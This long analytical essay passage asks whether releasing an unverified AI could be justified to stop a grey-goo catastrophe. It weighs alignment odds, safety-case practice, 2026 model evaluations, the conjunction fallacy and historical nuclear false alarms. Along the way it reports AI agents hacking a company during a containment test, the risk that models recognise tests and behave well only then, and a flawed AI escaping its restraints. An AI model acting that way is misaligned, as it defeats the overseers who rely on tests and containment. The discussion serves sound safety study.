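Nesov gave unstudied designs less than a 1% chance because he thought only a tiny share of possible AIs would be safe. Human morality is complicated, and he saw no reason an AI's goals would match it by default. If the builders left something out, the result would at best be a "killer jinni" that did not really understand their wishes. The builders could not let it act freely, and any slight flaw in their restraints would let it escape.

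The AI's goals also have to last. An AI that improves itself may rewrite its own program many times, and Nesov warned that a design is useless if its target has drifted after a trillion steps. If each of a trillion changes had a one-in-a-trillion chance of corrupting the goals, they would survive intact only about 37% of the time. VAuroch, who joined the discussion in about 2013, described how an arithmetic error could change the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰, so that nothing else would matter to it.

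On this view, safety measures added at the last minute do not help. Yudkowsky wrote that "Do the right thing" is the AI itself rather than a module, so no team can add it to a finished system. Nesov considered a team that gets a month to improve somebody else's AI. He argued that if the team has no workable plan by the deadline, its work has not improved the odds. Anyone trying to make a laboratory's AI safe while the goo spreads would have less than a month.

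His comparison with a 150-bit key shows how real progress can still be useless. Someone who knows 100 of the bits has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of guessing the rest. Learning ten more improves that chance 1,024-fold, but only to about 1 in 10¹².

The comparison assumes that the thief gets a single guess. If he could try a million keys a second, he would need up to 36 years to finish the search if he knew 100 bits, but less than two weeks if he knew 110. The single-guess assumption fits a release that may kill everyone, since that allows only one attempt, but it fits less well with the years of development beforehand, when builders can try many designs, see how they fail and discard them.

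### Whether partial safety work helps

In replies from about 2010, the commenter timtyler argued that the future would probably hold a range of outcomes, some better and some worse for the people now alive, rather than a simple pass or fail. He added that treating the problem as pass-or-fail could itself be dangerous, because people who believe in a pass mark may gamble on reaching it. He granted that most arrangements of a Boeing 747's parts do not fly, but wrote that this hardly matters to somebody planning a flight. One reply was that an aircraft can have any number of faults that would be fatal in the air. Another was that, however finely he graded the failures, any future with six billion dead was a losing one.

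Graded outcomes would change the values of success and failure, but partial work raises s even without them, just as studying can improve a student's chance of passing a pass/fail exam. Yvain, another commenter, made this argument in 2008. He thought an AI written with an incomplete theory of safety was already more likely to be benevolent than one written by a rival who had never considered safety, so research should continue until the last moment at which one could still be confident of finishing first.

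Whether Yvain or Nesov is right depends largely on how many separate requirements the builders must meet and how reliably they meet them. The table below assumes that every requirement is essential and that mistakes are independent.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 10 requirements | All of 100 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
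| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With ten requirements, careless builders have a fair chance of success, and every improvement helps. With a hundred, raising the chance of meeting each requirement from 90% to 95% makes success about 200 times more likely but still leaves it below 1%. Going from 95% to 99% makes the project a reasonable gamble. Partial work therefore raises s even when the target is small, but early work may raise it too little to justify a release.

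Builders who can correct their mistakes do better than the table implies. The commenter homunq expected people to build a series of AIs, each a little more intelligent than the last, and to learn from the unstable ones what kinds of mistakes they make. Many small accidents would happen before anyone could cause a fatal one. This is a good argument for an AI only slightly more capable than those before it, but a much weaker one for a system far more capable than any its builders have seen fail. A system that could defeat the goo would probably be that far ahead.

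### The probability that ignorance warrants

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. Applied to whether an unverified AI is aligned, it gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities, and someone who knows nothing about the AI's alignment has no basis for choosing a list. The probability is 50% if the possibilities are "aligned" and "misaligned", and 33% if they are "benevolent", "hostile" and "indifferent to humans". If the list contains every set of goals a mind could have, the probability is close to zero, because very few of them include human survival.

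It is better to ask how likely each theory of the target is to be true. Suppose someone finds Nesov's argument convincing but allows a 10% chance that partial safety work is enough, in which case the AI would be aligned half the time. Then a is about 5% even if the AI has no chance on Nesov's theory. With b and c at 0.3 and 0.8 as before, s is 1.2%. If d is 99.9%, release is the better bet unless that 10% estimate falls below about 0.8%. On these figures, refusing makes sense only for someone more than 99% sure that the target is small. Nesov's reasons are plausible, but nobody has tested them on a powerful AI, and they hardly support that much certainty.

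Anyone who gives the AI a 1.2% chance because the pessimists about AI might be wrong should also accept that the forecast of doom might be wrong. If there is a 2% chance that it is wrong and humanity would survive without the AI, refusal is again the better bet.

### From proof to safety cases

Verification would replace such guesses with evidence. In the 2008 discussion, Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky whether he believed that a human could be 100% certain that a design would not destroy humanity. He replied that he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what the builders meant by Friendliness, and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI had this property when they switched it on. The proof would assume that the chip's transistors worked correctly.

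Because the AI would then modify itself, he also wanted a theory of how it would reason about its own changes, including a condition it would try to prove before making each one. That way, every new version would keep the guarantee, which is one answer to the problem of the trillion steps.

Yudkowsky used "precise" to mean tightly limiting what to expect. He complained that many researchers made their ideas formal but not precise, by labeling parts of the mind they did not understand and then putting the labels into a logic. A proof about a symbol named "benevolence" shows nothing about benevolence. Even with a sound proof, the builders might have defined the wrong property. Yudkowsky could imagine surviving an attempt to meet this standard, but not an attempt that aimed lower. He had no such proof, and his standards had so far kept him from writing any code.

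Developers in 2026 offer test evidence, along with arguments about what it shows. They base this approach on the *safety case*, a practice from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a case for letting a model write software under supervision gives no evidence that it would be safe to let it rebuild the biosphere.

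OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

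According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, keep tamper-proof records of what the models do, and monitor them live with a system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which a run may not continue. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

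### What the tests of 2026 show

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its main alignment test is an automated audit that places the model in roughly 2,000 simulated situations, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far, and says the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. METR, a research organisation, and other outside evaluators tested the model before release. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to its testing, which it acknowledges still has limits.

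In its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's evaluations, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Other results are mixed. When tested as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in ordinary use, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

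These results count in favour of partial safety work. Nobody has proved anything about the goals of Opus 5.5, but Anthropic's methods have made it behave measurably better than its predecessors. Nesov could answer that an AI can behave well in tests and still have goals that would be disastrous in a more powerful system, and the audit's results don't rule this out.

The size of the audit also limits what it can establish. If a model behaved well in all 2,000 situations, and these were a fair sample of what it would meet after release, it could still misbehave in as many as one case in 670 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). An AI fighting the goo might make a million decisions, and at that rate about 1,500 of them could be bad. In practice the sample would not be fair, because nobody can simulate in advance the choices open to a system that understands the emergency better than its testers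 do.

A larger difficulty is that some of the evidence that a model is safe is also evidence that it is less capable. Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 remains far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that its failures limit its ability to replace scarce human experts in designing new biological weapons. These findings imply that Opus 5.5 could not stop a catastrophe that had defeated every human expert, so b would be close to zero for this model.

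Measurements of ability are becoming less informative. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the tests of the previous model's autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning that models now score too well for the tests to tell them apart. He thought Anthropic was relying on impressions instead.

The system card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) for its judgement of low risk, but parts of the report's argument would probably not apply to a far more capable system released to stop the goo. The report rests on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. An AI able to defeat the goo would probably have them. Other claims are that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, and somewhat likely to be mitigated if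 it is unknown and pervasive. These claims rely partly on monitoring and on *sandboxes*, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. Releasing the AI, as the dilemma requires, would remove both.

The claim that would still matter is that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the models in question, and alignment tests. These lines of evidence may share a weakness, because a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would make the results of the alignment tests and much of the experience with earlier models misleading. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. Going from the models of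 2026 to an AI that could save the world in days would be a change of this kind.

OpenAI was relying on containment when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. But it also writes that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and in the grey-goo case alignment would be the only safeguard.

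The incident shows that capable agents can take harmful actions nobody authorised, but not how often a more capable system would do so or whether its goals would be hostile to humanity. The better results from Opus 5.5 are just as hard to extrapolate. Suppose someone nevertheless raises the estimated chance that partial safety work is sufficient from 10% to 30% because of these results. With the other figures unchanged, a becomes 15% and s becomes 3.6%, so d would still have to exceed 96.4%.

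## The conjunction fallacy and predictions of near-term doom

A threshold of 96.4% is hard for any forecast to meet, and harder for one that combines several claims, because a single false claim makes the whole forecast false.

Two claims together cannot be more probable than either of them alone. Every day that is both rainy and windy is a rainy day, but some rainy days are calm, so tomorrow is at least as likely to be rainy as to be rainy and windy. In general,

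P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

whether or not A and B have anything to do with each other. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the *conjunction rule*. People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination to be more probable than one of its parts.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a description of a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

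They proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, a habit they called the *representativeness heuristic*. Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller". When the researchers removed the personality sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

The result surprised them, and they tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make students notice the rule.

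| How they asked about Linda | People | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| The same, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement, graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

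Physicians committed the conjunction fallacy even on medical questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 practising physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. The physicians tended to rank having both symptoms as more likely than having partial paralysis. Over five such problems, an average of 91% made this mistake. When the researchers showed another group of 24 doctors that they had made the same mistake, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

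### Forecasts of war and disaster

The experiment closest to predictions of doom took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

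An invasion of Poland supplies a reason for a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations, which is otherwise hard to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among 245 students. On average, the students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, but they put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

The researchers suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the higher figure raises their estimate of the joint probability. A prediction of grey goo can lead to this mistake. Somebody may be 95% sure that self-copying machines would kill everyone if they escaped. That 95% makes the story frightening, but if the chance of an escape this year is 1%, the chance of both is 0.95%.

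These experiments are limited evidence about the dilemma. The forecasters' average estimates were below 1%, so the study shows how a story can inflate a small probability, but it doesn't show how people become nearly certain of doom. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, and warned that the results do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary life.

### Whether people misread the question

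Critics of the experiments argue that many participants gave sensible answers to a different question. A student who sees both statements may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. "Bank tellers and feminists" can refer to both groups combined, as "friends and colleagues" does. "Probable" can also mean "believable". A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), covering a talk by Yudkowsky on giant risks, called the fallacy a ridiculous example and objected that "Plausible does not mean probable".

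Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out such readings. They asked 62 of the physicians how they had interpreted a symptom, and 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. Another experiment used neither "and" nor "probable". Students watched 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and could win $25 if their chosen sequence came up. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence cannot appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money picked the longer one, presumably because its mix of colours is closer to the die's.

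Testing separate groups also removes the contrast that might cause a misreading. In his LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the statement about a suspension to mean a suspension without an invasion. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, cites a version of the Linda problem with the same design. The 86 participants ranked either "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller" among several other descriptions, with 1 as the most probable. On average, the feminist bank teller was ranked as more probable (3.3) than the bank teller (4.4).

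In 2001 Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran joint experiments on the question, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig expected the effect to disappear if people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and are feminists", a phrase that is hard to read as two separate groups. The results were mixed. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The average estimate was 10 in 100 for bank tellers, 19 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 20 for the clearer wording, so the ambiguity of "and" made no detectable difference.

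The same study did not find the effect with a second character, James, who had a bohemian childhood and dropped out of college. People estimated that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15 were Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the rule. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James did not seem enough like an artist, since people estimated that only 36 in 100 men like him were artists, while 58 in 100 women like Linda were feminists. If so, a detail misleads people mainly when it fits the story very well.

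The layout of the task also affects how often people make the error. *The conjunction fallacy in perception* tested judgments about what people see, and found that errors were common when participants ranked many statements at once and fell when they compared one combination with one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman had already reduced errors by changing how they asked a question. They asked students how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many had had one and were also over 55. When asked for percentages, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure, compared with 25% when the question was about 100 individual men. Asking first how many of those men were over 55 reduced this to 11%. The error therefore seems real but avoidable, at least for people who are prompted to compare the whole claim with its parts.

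High stakes do little to reduce the conjunction fallacy. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined experiments with 3,276 participants and found that rewards for correct answers helped only slightly (an effect of 0.19 standard deviations). Slowing down may help more. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) found that adults who thought aloud made fewer errors about people like Linda, although they did no better in games with poker chips. People with a few hours to decide about the goo would have a strong incentive to be right but little time to think aloud.

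### Four claims in one forecast

In the statement "Doom is imminent and only this AI can stop it," the part about d, the probability of catastrophe without release, combines four separate claims. All four are true by assumption in the thought experiment, but somebody would have to establish each of them in a real emergency.

| Claim | How it might be false in the grey-goo case |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe occurs | The instruments are faulty, or the machines are harmless |
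| It occurs before anyone can verify the AI | The machines run short of some element and spread over years |
| It is terminal | Some people survive in places the machines cannot reach |
| Nothing else stops it | Heat, radiation or copying errors destroy the machines |

The sentence also contains a fifth claim, that this AI can stop the catastrophe. The probability of that claim is part of s, the chance that release succeeds, so counting it in d as well would penalise release twice.

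Suppose somebody is 90% sure of each of four independent claims. The probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A 1% chance of rescue requires this joint probability to be 99%, so each claim must have a probability of about 99.75%. For the 3.6% chance of rescue estimated in the last section, each must have a probability of about 99.1%.

The claims are probably not independent. Machines that spread fast enough to beat the deadline are also harder to stop and more likely to kill everyone. This dependence can raise the chance that all four claims are true, but only up to a limit. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is lowest, at 60%, if no two can be false together, because their 10% chances of being false then add up to 40%. It is highest, at 90%, if the claims are always all true or all false. Being 99% sure of the forecast requires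 being at least 99% sure of every claim in it.

### How detail makes doom convincing

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied the conjunction fallacy to forecasts of catastrophe. An extra detail can only lower the probability of a story, but it often makes the story more convincing. He cites a study in which business students about to travel to Bangkok stated how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, students would pay $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and $7.44 for cover on the entire trip. They would pay the least for the most valuable policy, presumably because "the flight home" brings a particular disaster to mind.

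He thought the same bias could distort efforts to protect humanity. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the defence covers more cases. He thought measures that make humanity harder to wipe out by any means were even more valuable.

Yudkowsky's own 1999 forecast illustrates the problem, although the chapter does not discuss it. He predicted that nanoweapons would arrive before AI, that they would favour whoever struck first, that defences would always lose, and that the war would come before 2015. Each detail made the war easier to believe in by answering an obvious objection, but it also made the forecast less likely to be right, because every detail had to be true.

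People may be especially prone to the conjunction fallacy when the details suit their existing beliefs. PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction* (2021) describes a study led by Albert Wabnegger in which stronger believers in conspiracies made more conjunction errors about coronavirus conspiracies, and more religious people made more about miraculous healings. The study did not test people who expect technology to destroy the world. If the pattern extends to them, those who have spent years imagining grey goo, and would probably be the first to recognise it, would also be unusually likely to believe a detailed false alarm.

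Detailed reassurance has the same fault. Yudkowsky imagines somebody who is not worried about nanotechnological war because they expect a UN commission to develop the technology first and stop it from spreading until somebody builds a shield that can defeat every accidental or deliberate outbreak. They also expect these arrangements to last indefinitely. If any part of this fails, humanity may die. The conjunction rule therefore counts against whichever forecast depends on more things going as predicted, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic.

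### The many routes to catastrophe

The most important reply to the four-claim calculation is that catastrophe could happen in more than one way. Yudkowsky calls human extinction within the next century a *disjunctive* event, meaning that any one of several things could cause it, such as a nuclear war, an engineered disease, runaway nanotechnology or something nobody has foreseen. Adding another possible cause can only raise the total probability.

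People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen (a conjunction) and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will (a disjunction). If seven things must all go right and each has a 90% chance, there is a 48% chance that they all do. If each of seven disasters has a 10% chance, there is a 52% chance that at least one strikes. Yudkowsky adds that a list of alternatives makes an awkward, unpoetic prophecy, which may be why futurists prefer a single story.

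Someone who rejects each story of doom because it is too detailed may underestimate the overall risk. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of ending humanity this century, the total risk is about 40%.

The list has to be accurate, however. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how small errors can build up in arguments of this kind. If somebody lists twenty independent dangers and gives each a 5% chance when the right figure is 1%, the chance of at least one occurring comes out at 64% instead of 18%. A writer who wants to frighten people can also raise the total by adding more dangers to the list.

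### Possibilities that nobody lists

A second reply draws on *support theory*, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that the same event can seem more probable under a fuller description. In the theory, the judged probability of one hypothesis as against another is

support for the first / (support for the first + support for the second)

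where support is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Suppose "humanity dies out" has a support of 1 and "humanity survives" a support of 9, so that extinction seems 10% likely. If somebody mentions war, disease and nanotechnology by name, each may bring its own evidence to mind, and their combined support may be 2. Extinction then seems 2/11, or 18%, likely, although nobody has learned anything new.

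The forecasters' two averages in the Istanbul experiment contradict each other, but the contradiction does not show which is wrong. The invasion story may have led one group to give too high a figure, or the other group may have given too low a figure because nobody had reminded them how a break in relations might come about. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. A detailed scenario can thus draw attention to a possibility people have overlooked, and those who dismiss doom because they cannot picture it may need such a scenario.

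Describing more routes to an outcome does not always raise estimates of its probability. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed earlier findings that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of every path to it, apparently because each probability is small. They traced much of this effect to a small group of people who gave extremely low answers. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* explains that people who know very little tend to fall back on something like the principle of indifference, so their answer can depend on how the question divides the possibilities.

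Support theory applies to survival as much as to doom. In an emergency, the people who raise the alarm will probably describe the catastrophe hour by hour and dismiss survival as "a miracle". Survival would then seem less likely than it is, because it can also happen in several ways and needs only one of the four claims to be false. The people deciding whether to release the AI should therefore list the ways the alarm might be wrong as carefully as the ways the goo might spread. To justify 99% confidence in doom, the combined probability of all the ways the alarm might be wrong, including those nobody has thought of, must be no more than 1%.

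### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a forecast into stages can also make it look less probable than it is. Yudkowsky named this the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his explanation of the error.

People often multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability of four claims together is

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

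so each claim needs the probability it would have if all the earlier ones were true. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. If each stage has a 50% chance, the total is 1.6%. But a candidate who has won the first four stages is much stronger than he looked at the start, and Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had not changed his picture of Trump enough when he imagined those victories. Trump won the nomination.

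Two further errors push in the same direction. One is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome might come about another way. The other is to avoid extreme probabilities, which lets a sceptic make almost anything seem unlikely by adding stages. Somebody who never gives any claim more than 95% will never put the chance of four independent claims all being true above about 81%, even when disaster is clearly imminent.

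Yudkowsky called one of jefftk's own estimates a ridiculous example of the fallacy. The estimate was about cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. jefftk replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, that he saw only one serious route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to imagine that the earlier stages really happened, and that his first version had too many categories for "other" failures. He still thought that estimating each step was better than guessing the overall probability, and noted that businesses use this method, with fairly good results, to estimate how many visitors will become customers.

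The same dispute has arisen over forecasts of catastrophe from AI. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the claim that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six conditional stages. His probabilities for them were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%, and he later raised the total to more than 10%. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that this method produces too low an estimate, and that survival, not catastrophe, requires many things to go right. The result is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Halving the doubt at every stage, so that 65% becomes 82.5% and so on, raises Carlsmith's 5% to about 29%.

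Soares's objection shows that the 66% in the four-claim calculation should not be taken as an estimate of d. The calculation assumes that the claims are independent and uses 90% for each claim only as an illustration. Suppose several laboratories have watched the goo consume a city. They might be 99.9% sure that the danger is real, 99.9% sure that it will spread everywhere before anyone can verify the AI, 99% sure that nobody would then survive, and 98% sure that nothing else would stop it, each given the claims before it. Multiplying these gives 96.8%, which is just high enough to justify releasing an AI with a 3.6% chance of success, but not one with a 1% chance.

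Using conditional probabilities cannot remove the doubt about other remedies. If someone is only 98% sure that nothing else would work given that the other three claims are true, then d is at most 98%, even if those three are certain. This limit doesn't depend on a long list of stages or on assuming independence, so the charge of multiple-stage fallacy does not apply to it.

### Doom at some time and doom this week

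The many routes to catastrophe make it more likely that humanity will eventually die out. But releasing an AI before verifying it is justified only if doom is likely in the near future, and the many routes are much weaker evidence for that. If ten dangers together pose a 40% risk of extinction over a century, spread evenly, the risk is about 0.5% in any one year and about 1 in 10,000 in any one week.

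A danger of this kind is a reason to work on safer AI. If the danger is 0.5% a year, delaying release by a year for more testing carries very little risk. If that testing would raise the AI's chance of success from 3.6% to just 3.62%, it is worth the delay, even for people who have already decided to release the system eventually.

The many routes to doom also don't show that this AI is the only remedy. A disease, a war and a cloud of self-copying machines have to be countered in different ways, and the more varied the dangers are, the less likely one untested system is to be the only answer to whichever comes first. Some estimates of doom also include catastrophes that the AI itself might cause. Anyone using such an estimate as d must first remove that part, because it is a reason to keep the AI switched off.

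Evidence can still make a very unlikely event nearly certain. Raising the probability of doom this week from 1 in 10,000 to 99% would take evidence about a million times more likely to appear if doom were coming than if it were not. Independent laboratories that watched the goo spread and measured its growth might have evidence that strong that a disaster had begun. They would have much weaker evidence that no one anywhere would survive it or find another way to stop it, because nobody would have seen such a disaster run its course. An argument made in advance, however detailed, would not provide even those measurements.

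## How reliable warnings of imminent catastrophe have been

In an emergency, those measurements would have to come from instruments, which sometimes give false alarms. How strongly an alarm supports a d of 99% depends on how often false alarms happen and how likely the catastrophe was before the alarm.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a monitoring station watches for self-copying machines. In any given week there is a one-in-a-million chance that some have escaped. If they have, the station's alarm sounds 99% of the time. If they have not, it still sounds in one week out of 10,000, or about once in 190 years. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

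(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1%

In a hundred million weeks, the machines would escape about 100 times, and the alarm would catch 99 of those escapes. There would also be about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. That puts d at 1%, and under the simplest form of the release inequality, releasing an AI is then permissible only if it is more than 99% likely to turn out well.

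The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is to appear if the catastrophe is real than if it is not. For this alarm, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. Multiplying the odds of catastrophe before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the probability starts at one in a million, raising it to 99% requires a ratio of about 100 million, and raising it to 99.9% requires about a billion.

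A single detector could reach a billion only if it gave a false alarm about once in 19 million years. Nobody could check such a claim, because even fifty years without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, only that false alarms happen less than about once in 17 years.

Two detectors of the original quality are much more reliable together if their faults are unrelated. When both sound, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 98 million, which is enough for 99% confidence that the alarm is real, and a third detector raises that well above 99.9%. But if something like a bad software update sets off both detectors in one week out of 100,000, the chance that a double alarm is real drops to about 9%, and a third detector with the same weakness would hardly change it.

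### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States designed its missile warning system not to depend on one kind of detector. Satellites scanned for the heat of a burning missile motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Senators Hart and Goldwater had investigated the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

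On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command posts falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that it did not look like a local fault and matched the kind of attack officers had practised for. A military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to raise the number to 2,200.

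The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account of that night by Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was convinced that the country had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, his assistant phoned a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

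By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says six minutes passed before satellite data failed to confirm the attack. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow fed the live display. The four command posts seemed to corroborate one another because they had all received the same false data, much as a bad update would set off both of the detectors above.

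In a smaller error on 3 June 1980, the bomber and missile command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros in a routine message with 2s. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers recognised the error within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the number of missiles shown did not change as it would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things.

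Such events were common. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four of the possible threats led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people. The causes were the simulated attack, the faulty chip, a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and a Soviet training exercise in which one of four real missiles seemed to be on an unusual course. Nobody had ever convened the last stage, a "missile attack conference" with the president.

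Four alarms in 78 weeks is about 500 times the false-alarm rate of the imaginary detector. If the chance of a Soviet attack during those 18 months was as high as 1%, an alarm that reached a threat assessment had about a 1 in 400 chance of being real before anyone looked at the details. The officers were right to start by assuming an alarm was false, and their checks only had to confirm that.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the incidents of June 1980 had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. In 1985 testimony, GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, described the forces as having come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a bomber can take off by mistake without starting a war. But the margin of safety depended partly on circumstances. Wright notes that officers doubted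 the 1979 warning from the outset because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. A few months later, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, the same warning would reasonably have alarmed people more, because warnings are most convincing in a crisis, whether or not they are true.

### Petrov's alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov had reason to be tense, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command.

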